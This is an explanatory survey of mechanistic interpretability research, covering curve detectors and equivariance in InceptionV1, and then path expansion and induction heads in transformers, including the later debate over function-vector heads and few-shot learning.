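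Strong activations are also very rare. Across the dataset, most images with a curve make the neuron fire weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues argued that a fairer measure weights the frequency of each activation, *p*(*a*), by its size, giving *a* · *p*(*a*). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The evidence that strong firing means a curve is therefore much better than the evidence that the neuron fires only for curves.

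Cammarata and colleagues used drawn curves for tighter control. Some raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Corners produced weaker responses, but gradually rounding them into arcs strengthened the response. Colour and brightness made little difference. But barely perceptible changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, which they took as a sign that the detectors are fragile.

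In the rotation test, Olah and colleagues took photographs that activated one detector, turned them gradually, and plotted the responses of all ten detectors. As one detector's response faded, the next one's rose. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill the gaps between some of the preferred orientations. Hubel and Wiesel ran a similar test when they turned a slit of light in front of a cat. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset examples, synthetic stimuli and tuning curves they used are classic methods of visual neuroscience. The field therefore influenced how they reached their result.

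### The weights of a curve detector

Experiments with stimuli can cover only the images someone thought to try, but the weights into a neuron show everything in the previous layer that can excite or inhibit it.

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. The 5×5 grid of weights between an early detector and a later one with the same orientation contains an arc of positive numbers surrounded by zeros and small negative ones. The later neuron thus responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. The weights along the arc are negative when the two detectors have opposite orientations.

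A smaller grid with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the later neuron detects arches, and takes input from an early arch detector and an early detector for the opposite shape, a bowl:

$$W_{\text{arch}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\2&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{bowl}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2&0\\-2&0&-2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The bias is −1. Each early detector has an activation of 1 wherever its own shape passes and 0.5 wherever the opposite shape passes. An arch in the image runs through all three of the nonzero positions, so the later neuron receives

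$$3(2)(1)+3(-2)(0.5)-1=2$$

A bowl runs through the left, bottom and right positions, and the bottom one has zero weight. The neuron receives

$$2(2)(0.5)+2(-2)(1)-1=-3$$

The ReLU turns this into 0. Without the negative weights from the bowl detector, the totals would have been 5 for the arch and 1 for the bowl. Inhibition weakens the response to the right shape but removes the response to the wrong one. Cammarata and colleagues found that the early curve detectors in InceptionV1 have a weak second response 180 degrees from the preferred orientation, but the ones in mixed3b don't.

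InceptionV1 often passes a layer's output through a smaller set of neurons before applying the larger grid of weights. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of these two steps together to get a single grid for each pair of neurons. The result is an approximation because it ignores the ReLU in between.

Neurons in later layers that rely on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces. This supports the curve interpretation, because clock detectors would be of little use for detecting circles.

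### One template for many neurons

The arcs of weights for the ten curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found this kind of symmetry throughout InceptionV1. A function *f* is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

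For the curve detectors, *f*(*x*) is the list of ten activations at one position, and *g* is a rotation by 36 degrees. Turning the image by 36 degrees moves each activation one place along the list, at least approximately. The weights have a matching symmetry. If *T* rotates a feature, then

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where the grid of weights turns as well. Ten early detectors connected to ten later ones have 100 grids between them. If the symmetry were exact, only the angle between the two detectors would matter, and ten grids would describe all 100.

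Other families in InceptionV1 contain copies at different sizes, in different colours, or flipped left to right. Convolution already provides the most useful symmetry, between positions, so a researcher has one curve neuron per orientation to understand, while a neuroscientist may face tens of thousands of copies spread over the visual field.

Olah and colleagues also used the idea to predict what a new network would learn. They trained one with half its neurons forced to exist in 16 rotated copies, expecting it to learn similar families if they had understood InceptionV1 correctly. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it, but it learned detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. The test was not severe, since they judged the resemblance by eye and the design favoured features that come in rotated versions. Still, the network could have learned unrecognizable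 features instead.

Real families of neurons fit the equation only approximately. Some lack a member, and one neuron may have slightly different connections from the others in its family, which an analyst who studied only the template would overlook. The diagrams also make the pattern look cleaner than it usually is, because Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured equivariance numerically instead of by eye, though for shifts of the image instead of rotations. Networks whose intermediate features were more equivariant tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

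### The hand-written replacement

The seventh and most demanding argument is that if the researchers understand how the network detects curves, they should be able to build a curve detector without training one. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report doing this with a small Python program, written by Olah, that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Olah chose the values without looking at the original network's weights, and the circuit has around 50,000 parameters.

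The hand-written network starts with Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. These feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those combine into the final curve detectors. At every stage the positive weights follow the shape being built, as in the arch example, and each family consists of rotated copies. Shah estimates that equivariance reduces the amount one has to understand by a factor of about 50, which helps explain how a short program could specify so many weights.

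On drawn curves, the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Shah adds that they weren't robust to colours and textures as the originals were. The program therefore captured the geometry of curve detection but left out much of what the original network uses to detect curves in photographs, where a curve may be the edge of a cup or a change from grass to gravel.

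In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls writing weights by hand a very high standard of understanding. It is certainly a higher standard than a verbal description, because you can't choose the weights from a vague idea. But a working replacement only proves that the algorithm is good enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm comes from reading its weights.

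### Dog heads and blurry backgrounds

Curves are an easy case because they are simple and close to the input. A circuit for dog heads spans four layers and has a harder task, because a dog may face either way. InceptionV1 handles this with two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, but in the last step both pathways excite some of the same neurons. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". A network could instead solve the problem crudely, by checking for an eye, a snout and some fur anywhere in the region.

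They also mention that the circuit behaves somewhat like an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A simplified version makes this clear. Let *L* and *R* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and suppose each pathway subtracts all of the other's evidence. The final neuron then computes

$$\max(0,L-R)+\max(0,R-L)=|L-R|$$

This is large when the evidence favors one direction and zero when it favors both equally, as it might for a jumble of dog parts. The real inhibition is only partial, and some connections bypass the two pathways.

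The positions of the weights matter here too. A neuron for a head with a neck is excited by a head only on the side where the head should be. When the two pathways meet, the excitatory regions extend in different directions from the centre, so that the snouts end up in the same place. In his slides, Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. This result is better evidence than a diagram because it shows that the network depends on the neuron as the circuit implies.

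Researchers found high-low frequency detectors without looking for them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth shading on the other. Many of the photographs that activate them show a sharp object, such as a hummingbird or a microphone, against a blurred background.

To find out how the network builds these neurons, the researchers looked for a simpler description of their incoming weights. Let $V_{c,p}$ be the weight from earlier neuron *c* at position *p*. They approximated the weights as a sum of two terms:

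$$V_{c,p}\approx C_{c,1}S_{1,p}+C_{c,2}S_{2,p}$$

The non-negative values in *C* specify how much each earlier neuron belongs to each of two groups. The values in *S*, which can be positive or negative, specify where each group excites or inhibits the detector. This is a form of non-negative matrix factorization. One group responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, both almost regardless of orientation. One group excites each detector on one side, and the other group excites it on the opposite side. Rotating this arrangement gives the rest of the family.

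Boundary detectors in the next layer make the most use of the family's output. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest connections to the family, eight help to detect boundaries. Which side is blurred makes little difference to their response, which makes sense if their function is to find where an object ends.

The circuits articles also describe patterns larger than a single circuit. In weight banding, the weights of the last convolutional layer form horizontal stripes when the network averages over all positions after that layer. In branch specialization, neurons with related functions are concentrated in one of a network's parallel branches. Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* gives the example of InceptionV1's curve neurons, which are all in the same branch of mixed3b.

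### Objections to the neuron-by-neuron approach

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) that the field relied too much on intuition. They said researchers looked at a few striking examples, found a description that felt right and seldom stated what result would prove it wrong. One of their case studies was work on single neurons.

Olah and colleagues' partial answer was that statements about circuits are easy to falsify, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen after a change to its weights. The dog-head edit and the hand-written curve detectors are tests of this sort. They conceded that such precision comes with a narrow scope, since a statement about one circuit covers very little of the model's behaviour.

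The complaint about hand-picked examples is harder to dismiss. The team did its most careful analysis of photographs for only one of the ten neurons, and it picked the family they belong to partly because curves are simple to draw. Olah answered in 2020 that the team had gone through thousands of neurons systematically. By its own estimates, the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well, including about 80% of the neurons in the early layers. It understood the later layers much less well, and no outsider had checked most of the labels.

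Morcos and colleagues had raised a different problem in 2018, when they deleted neurons and found that the class-selective ones mattered no more to overall accuracy than the rest. Olah lists this work among the sceptical literature. It is a good reason not to assume that a neuron matters because it is easy to describe. It is weaker evidence against circuits, because a neuron can have an understandable function without being selective for a class. A curve detector responds to clocks, cups and car wheels, so their measure of selectivity would count it as unselective. Average accuracy can also hide a large effect on a few images, such as those of animals facing right.

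Olah and colleagues say that the curve detectors have many small connections whose role they don't understand, though they saw no sign that anything besides curves makes the detectors fire. These connections could still matter, because a thousand small weights can add up to as much as one large one. The best test would be to rebuild a network from only the parts that researchers can explain and measure how much worse it performs. The curve program was a step towards this, and its trouble with colours and textures suggests that some of what it omitted was important.

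Polysemantic neurons make it harder to read algorithms from weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues considered this a major obstacle, and found a case where the network had a clean car detector and then spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful directions in the early layers of InceptionV1, instead of taking neurons as given. This split some polysemantic neurons into understandable parts and revealed more curve detectors, at orientations between those of the known neurons. These results support the original claim that features are directions, but they also mean that the known set of curve detectors, the best-studied family in the network, had been incomplete.

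The most serious practical objection may be how long the work takes. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. They reply that a family's basic function is usually obvious at a glance from its feature visualizations and top photographs, and that this one took longer because they kept finding more structure. But later experiments found that these quick methods give only limited help with identifying causes, and the circuit-based tests that would make up for this take longer.

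Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic because recurring patterns such as equivariance save labour, society might pay for a great deal of human auditing if the stakes were high enough, and larger models might be easier to understand in some respects.

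Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's 2023 comparison of nine vision models counts against the last of these hopes. People found individual units no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data, and none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1. The comparison tested only single units, so a network with confusing neurons might still have clear directions or circuits. In 2026, Colin and colleagues found a flaw in such tests that also makes comparisons between networks less certain. But their own test doesn't support the hope either, since people were worst at locating the features of DINOv2, a modern and capable model.

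Automation is another way to reduce the labour. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) follows the Distill articles but finds the circuit with an algorithm that removes connections a chosen feature doesn't need. Andrade (2025) applied this approach to whole categories in AlexNet. The program scores each connection by its estimated contribution to the output for one category, such as a breed of dog, and removes the lowest-scoring ones until accuracy falls to a set threshold. It then tests the remaining circuit on new images.

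*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports results for the same kind of procedure on all 1,000 of AlexNet's categories. The median circuit needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well a circuit can replace it. This suggests that most connections contribute little to recognizing any one category, which is some reassurance about the small weights. But 5% of AlexNet's 60 million weights is still about three million, and the algorithm doesn't show what any of them do.

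## Circuits in transformers and the discovery of induction heads

When Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and began studying language models, two of the methods they had used on InceptionV1 stopped working. One was feature visualization, which changes the input a little at a time. This works for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but tokens come from a fixed list, and none lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers can instead use gradient ascent on the vectors that represent tokens, but they usually end up with a vector that matches no token, so there is no text to read.

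The other was starting from individual neurons. In a layer with a ReLU, the axes of the activation space matter because the function acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no such function. Layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and write to it by adding the output of another matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that one could therefore rotate the whole stream without changing the model's behaviour. If an early layer writes with the matrix $W_O$, a later layer reads with $W_I$, and $R$ is any rotation, then

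$$(W_I R^{\mathsf T})(R\,W_O) = W_I W_O$$

The rotation changes every coordinate of the residual stream, but the later layer receives exactly what it received before. A single coordinate therefore needn't mean anything. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis.

The product $W_I W_O$ doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and it works like a table of weights from the early layer directly to the later one, even if there are many layers in between. This suggested a way to avoid interpreting the vectors in the middle of a language model. People already understand the tokens that go in and the next-token scores that come out. If one could multiply out everything in between, the whole computation would be a relation between tokens.

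Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLP layers because their method only works if the middle of the model is close to linear. Their models had at most two layers, usually with 12 attention heads per layer, while GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. They also ignored biases and layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. Leaving out the MLPs was by far the biggest simplification, since those layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The team had tried to interpret MLP neurons but made little progress, which they later attributed to superposition.

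### Two matrices for each head

The usual description of an attention head has four matrices. For each position, the head computes a query $W_Qx$, a key $W_Kx$ and a value $W_Vx$ from the residual stream vector $x$. It scores a pair of positions by multiplying the query of the later one with the key of the earlier one, and converts the scores into proportions with a softmax. It then adds up the values in those proportions and multiplies the result by $W_O$ before adding it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues collapsed these steps into two equations:

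$$A_{ij}=\underset{j\le i}{\text{softmax}}\big(x_i^{\mathsf T}\,W_Q^{\mathsf T}W_K\,x_j\big),\qquad h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the proportion of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $h(x)_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$.

The four matrices appear only in two pairs. $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\mathsf T}W_K$ determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ determines what it copies from them. Running a model this way would be horribly inefficient, as Elhage and colleagues say, but this description separates where a head attends from what it copies, which the standard description mixes together. It also shows that the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs to the residual stream.

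### From no layers to one

Take the smallest possible transformer, one with no layers at all. It turns the current token into a vector with the embedding matrix $W_E$, and turns that vector straight into scores for the next token (logits) with the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The whole model is

$$T = W_U W_E$$

A zero-layer transformer moves no information between positions, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. For example, it might learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The term $W_UW_E$ also appears in the equation for every larger transformer, because the residual stream always provides a direct path from the embedding to the output.

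With one layer of heads, the output is the unembedding applied to a sum: the original embedding plus whatever each head has added. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term per route through the model. If $t_i$ marks the token at position $i$ (a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else), the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\;t_j$$

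Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The first term is the direct path, and each of the others passes through one head. The same substitution turns the attention score into $t_i^{\mathsf T}\,(W_E^{\mathsf T}W^h_{QK}W_E)\,t_j$. Both formulas omit the positional information that a head also uses. Each head has two tables, one for QK and one for OV, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

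Together, the two tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns made up of an earlier source token, the current token and a predicted next token. One example is "keep … in mind". The QK table gives "in" a high score for attending to an earlier "keep", and the OV table shows that attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "in" and "at" each give half their attention to "keep", and that the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and from "keep" to "bay" are both 4. The head then adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" after either "in" or "at". This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but as a side effect it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because what the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which token is attending. Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs in their models.

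Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries and found that most heads mainly copied, raising the probability of the token they attended to. They measured copying with the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, so a table with mostly positive eigenvalues copies on average. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them.

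"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression, where every coefficient is readable but there are too many to keep in mind. The comparison slightly overstates how readable these models are. As a footnote mentions, the softmax divides attention among all the tokens in the text, so a QK entry gives a score, and the amount of attention that score produces depends on the other tokens.

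### What a second layer adds

Without some interaction between layers, a second layer would only provide more skip-trigrams. The interaction comes from the residual stream, because second-layer heads read what first-layer heads have written. Write $h_1$ for a first-layer head and $h_2$ for a second-layer head. With the first layer's attention patterns and the second layer's held fixed, the route from input to output is

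$$\Big(\text{Id}+\sum h_2\Big)\Big(\text{Id}+\sum h_1\Big)=\text{Id}+\sum h_1+\sum h_2+\sum h_2h_1$$

where Id is the identity, which leaves the stream as it is. The last sum contains pairs of heads in which the second moves on information that the first has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, since it works through the values, and they call each pair a virtual attention head. Two layers of 12 heads produce 144 of them. In the model they analysed, removing all these pairs from the calculation, with the attention patterns frozen, hardly affected its predictions.

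The first layer can also change where second-layer heads attend. This is called Q-composition when the first layer's output affects a later head's queries, and K-composition when it affects the keys. In either case, the attention score can depend on more than the two tokens involved, so a table of token pairs cannot represent it.

To find such interactions, they multiplied the matrices of each pair of heads and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. The original diagram showed K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and almost nothing else. A bug had hidden some of the other connections, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the second-layer heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The main connection, which led to the discovery of induction heads, remains in the corrected diagram.

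### Building an induction head

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the string ABCAB as an example. The last token is B, and the only earlier B was followed by C, so a model that continues repeated patterns should predict C. The circuit that makes this prediction uses two attention heads.

1. The first-layer head always attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the current position's residual stream, in a part of the stream that doesn't hold the token's own identity. The stream at C now contains the information that the token before it was B.
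2. At the final B, the second-layer head forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from what the first head wrote, so they describe each position's previous token. The query matches the key at C.
3. The second head attends to C, and its OV matrix copies, so the logit of C rises.

Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0. The second head's attention from the final B is then:

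| Position | Token | What the first head wrote | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | previous token was A | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | C | previous token was B | 5 | 97.4% |
| 4 | A | previous token was C | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | B | previous token was A | 0 | 0.7% |

The earlier B at position 2 gets almost no attention, although it is the same token as the current one, because the keys describe what came before each position. In matrix form, the term of the attention score that does this is

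$$t_i^{\mathsf T}\;\big(W_E^{\mathsf T}\,W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\,W_E\big)\;t_{j-1}$$

This compares the current token with the one before position $j$. For the circuit to work, the matrix in brackets must give high scores to pairs of identical tokens, and the second head's OV table must copy.

A one-layer model can't do this in general, because its attention scores depend only on the tokens at $i$ and $j$ and their positions. It can imitate the behavior in special cases. Tokenizers often have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some one-layer heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph", because the source token contains the continuation.

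Elhage and colleagues tested the account in two ways. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary knowledge of language was useless, and the second-layer heads still attended to the right places. They also calculated the eigenvalues of the two matrices in the theory, and both sets were strongly positive for all the induction heads. This was a real test because they had picked these heads for their large K-composition, which alone wouldn't make the eigenvalues positive.

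Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a stricter test in a comment published with the follow-up paper. His group replaced the attention patterns in similar two-layer models with idealized ones and measured how much of each head's contribution remained. They defined that contribution as the performance lost when the head was deleted. Making the first head attend only to the previous token preserved 99% of its contribution. Making the induction head attend only to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, preserved about 65%. Allowing two-token matches added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

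Models that put information about position into the residual stream can also produce this behaviour in another way. An early head can find the previous copy of the current token and copy its position, and a later head can shift that position forward by one. The follow-up paper reports evidence of this in GPT-2.

### The case for a larger role

In-context learning is a model's ability to use what it has read in the current text without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models, including small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, and a series of ordinary transformers with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

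"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Its score compares the average loss on the 500th token of a text with the average loss on the 50th. If the loss is 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) lower at the 500th token, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability there, on a geometric average.

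Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because tracing the circuit through the weights was too hard in models with MLPs. To qualify, a head given a repeated random sequence must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and must raise that token's logit.

In every model with more than one layer, the difference in loss grew suddenly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a small bump there, the only one in the curve. The models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* also changed in ways that an induction head would cause. They became much better at finishing a repeated "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both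 earlier uses of "Mrs".

The table shows how Olsson and colleagues graded their six arguments as evidence that induction heads are responsible for *most* in-context learning.

| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
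| Deleting induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong without MLPs, medium with them, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | No grade | Plausibility |
| The mechanism explains why they should help | Weak without MLPs, no grade with them | No grade |
| Small and large models look alike on these measures | No grade | Analogy |

The architectural experiment is the cleverest. An induction head needs its keys to describe the previous token, which normally takes a second layer. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at every position with the key before it, in a proportion the model could learn:

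$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", one-layer models went through the sudden improvement that they otherwise never show, and two-layer models went through it earlier. That makes it much harder to dismiss the timing as a coincidence, but it shows only that this mechanism is enough to produce the improvement. A large model could still rely on others.

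The strongest evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning comes from ablations, in which heads are deleted from a model. In small attention-only models, deleting the induction heads removed nearly all of the in-context learning. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because deleting a head may also disrupt neurons that were adjusted to its usual output. Olsson and colleagues didn't run ablations on their large models, partly because of the cost.

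One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another handled a made-up classification task with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit, and the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. The same heads can evidently do more than copy, but a few heads chosen as examples can't show how much of a model's in-context learning comes from heads like them.

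"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes the most serious alternative to its own explanation. The sudden change during training may be the point at which a model first learns to use its layers together. Many other mechanisms would then form at the same time as induction heads, and some of them might contribute more to in-context learning in a large model. The study also had only about 15 saved versions of each large model, so it could not time the change precisely.

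Oddly, after the change the score was roughly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, even though larger models are better at using a prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the part of the text that the score measures. A theory that explains the score therefore may not explain the abilities that drew people to in-context learning.

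### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples and the model has to solve another. In 2023–24 Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues proposed a different mechanism for it, in which certain heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of a task such as giving a word's opposite. Adding the vector to the computation makes a model perform the task without examples.

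Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They identified induction heads by how well they attended to the correct tokens in repeated random sequences. The top 2% of heads on each measure overlapped little, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. But a top head of one kind usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure, so the two properties are related.

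Deleting function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than deleting induction heads did. Deleting induction heads still reduced it more than deleting random heads, as earlier studies had found. Yin and Steinhardt suspected that heads with both properties were responsible for this difference, so they repeated the experiment but kept the top function-vector heads intact. In models above a billion parameters, deleting induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as deleting random heads. Deleting function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

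This comparison isn't entirely even, because function-vector heads are identified by how much they improve few-shot answers, so we would expect removing them to hurt few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this circularity by testing on different tasks from those they used to pick the heads. The weak effect of removing induction heads doesn't have this problem, and it is stronger evidence against the 2022 hypothesis. However, the experiment protected heads with both properties from removal, so it doesn't show which property makes those heads useful.

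The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, deleting induction heads affected this difference more than deleting function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because researchers used "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities.

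The difference between the two kinds of head also depends on model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, they had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so researchers who worked only on small models would have had little reason to suspect a second mechanism. This dependence on size is evidence against a strong form of universality.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start training as induction heads and change later, while no head in their models changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that simple copying makes the more abstract mechanism easier to learn. If so, induction heads could be important to few-shot learning during training but mostly dispensable for it afterwards.

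Later experiments mostly fit this division, though several used few-shot tasks and still found some role for induction heads. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Crosbie and Shutova (2025) found that deleting the top induction heads significantly worsened performance on language and abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute this kind of result to heads with both properties. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied the same precaution to three kinds of model: an ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, deleting function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than deleting induction heads did. The grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, so the relative importance of the two kinds of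 head also depends on the architecture.

Induction heads do very well at repeating or continuing a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance on synthetic token sequences after these heads were deleted. A 3-billion-parameter model did badly without them but remained above chance, and deleting the same number of other heads made little difference. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores hurt a model's ability to recall a list in order more than removing random heads did. They borrowed this task from research on human memory.

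*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training reduced in-context learning, and encouraging it increased in-context learning. This is better causal evidence than the fact that the two appear at about the same time in training. But in-context learning was again measured as the difference in loss between early and late tokens, so the result doesn't settle whether induction heads drive few-shot learning.

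*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) shows how easily deletion experiments can exaggerate the role of a head. In eight small open models, removing the best induction head reduced in-context copying much more than removing random heads, but removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP layer is much larger than a single head, so the comparison isn't a fair ranking of the two, but the results do show that a head can be necessary for a behaviour without being the main thing that produces it.

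*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do more than plain copying. It can do something close to smoothing, an old technique in which a language model mixes statistics from long and short contexts when exact matches are rare. As a rough illustration, suppose a match in the ABCAB example scores 1 instead of 5. C then gets only about 40% of the attention, and the other positions share the rest equally. The head still favours C, but it also raises A and B according to how often they occur. The proof does not establish whether trained models use the circuit this way.

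In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads suddenly appear in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weight space, and found in experiments that three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time it takes for the head to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

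The discovery of the induction circuit has held up better than the larger hypothesis about in-context learning. Induction heads work as Elhage and colleagues inferred from the weights, and they matter for repeating and continuing earlier text. But function-vector heads are now the better-supported explanation for few-shot learning in models above about a billion parameters.

### Linear algebra, compiled programs and earlier work on attention

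The sources of this work are easier to identify than those of the curve detectors because the derivation is short. It clearly draws on linear algebra, since it involves multiplying out products of sums, grouping matrices, and calculating eigenvalues. Little of the mathematics was new. Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with an earlier derivation of the same sum over paths, in a paper about what transformers can express. *The Residual Expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the general idea back to ResNets, image networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total. Elhage and colleagues' contribution was to use the expansion to read algorithms from the weights of a trained model.

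The comparison with software has a different status. Elhage and colleagues describe their goal as reverse engineering, like a programmer who turns a compiled program back into readable source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah develops the comparison in detail:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The program's binary code | The weights |
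| The processor or virtual machine | The architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| A variable | A neuron or direction |

The comparison supports the view that understanding the variables matters most. A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y stand for, and someone working from a binary has to discover which parts of memory form a variable. Olah argues that a network's weights usually pose the same problem. Attention-only transformers are an exception, and he compares them to a function that can be described entirely by its arguments and return value, with no intermediate variables.

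The comparison with computer programs also gives a reason for optimism about very large networks. Nobody can test a program on every possible input, but its code is a finite description of what it does on all of them, and programmers can understand large binaries. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. A sceptic could answer that people wrote the original program and divided it into parts they could understand, while nobody did this for a trained network. Olah accepts part of this objection, noting that programs usually have memory layouts that are convenient to understand, while many neurons are not as easy to understand.

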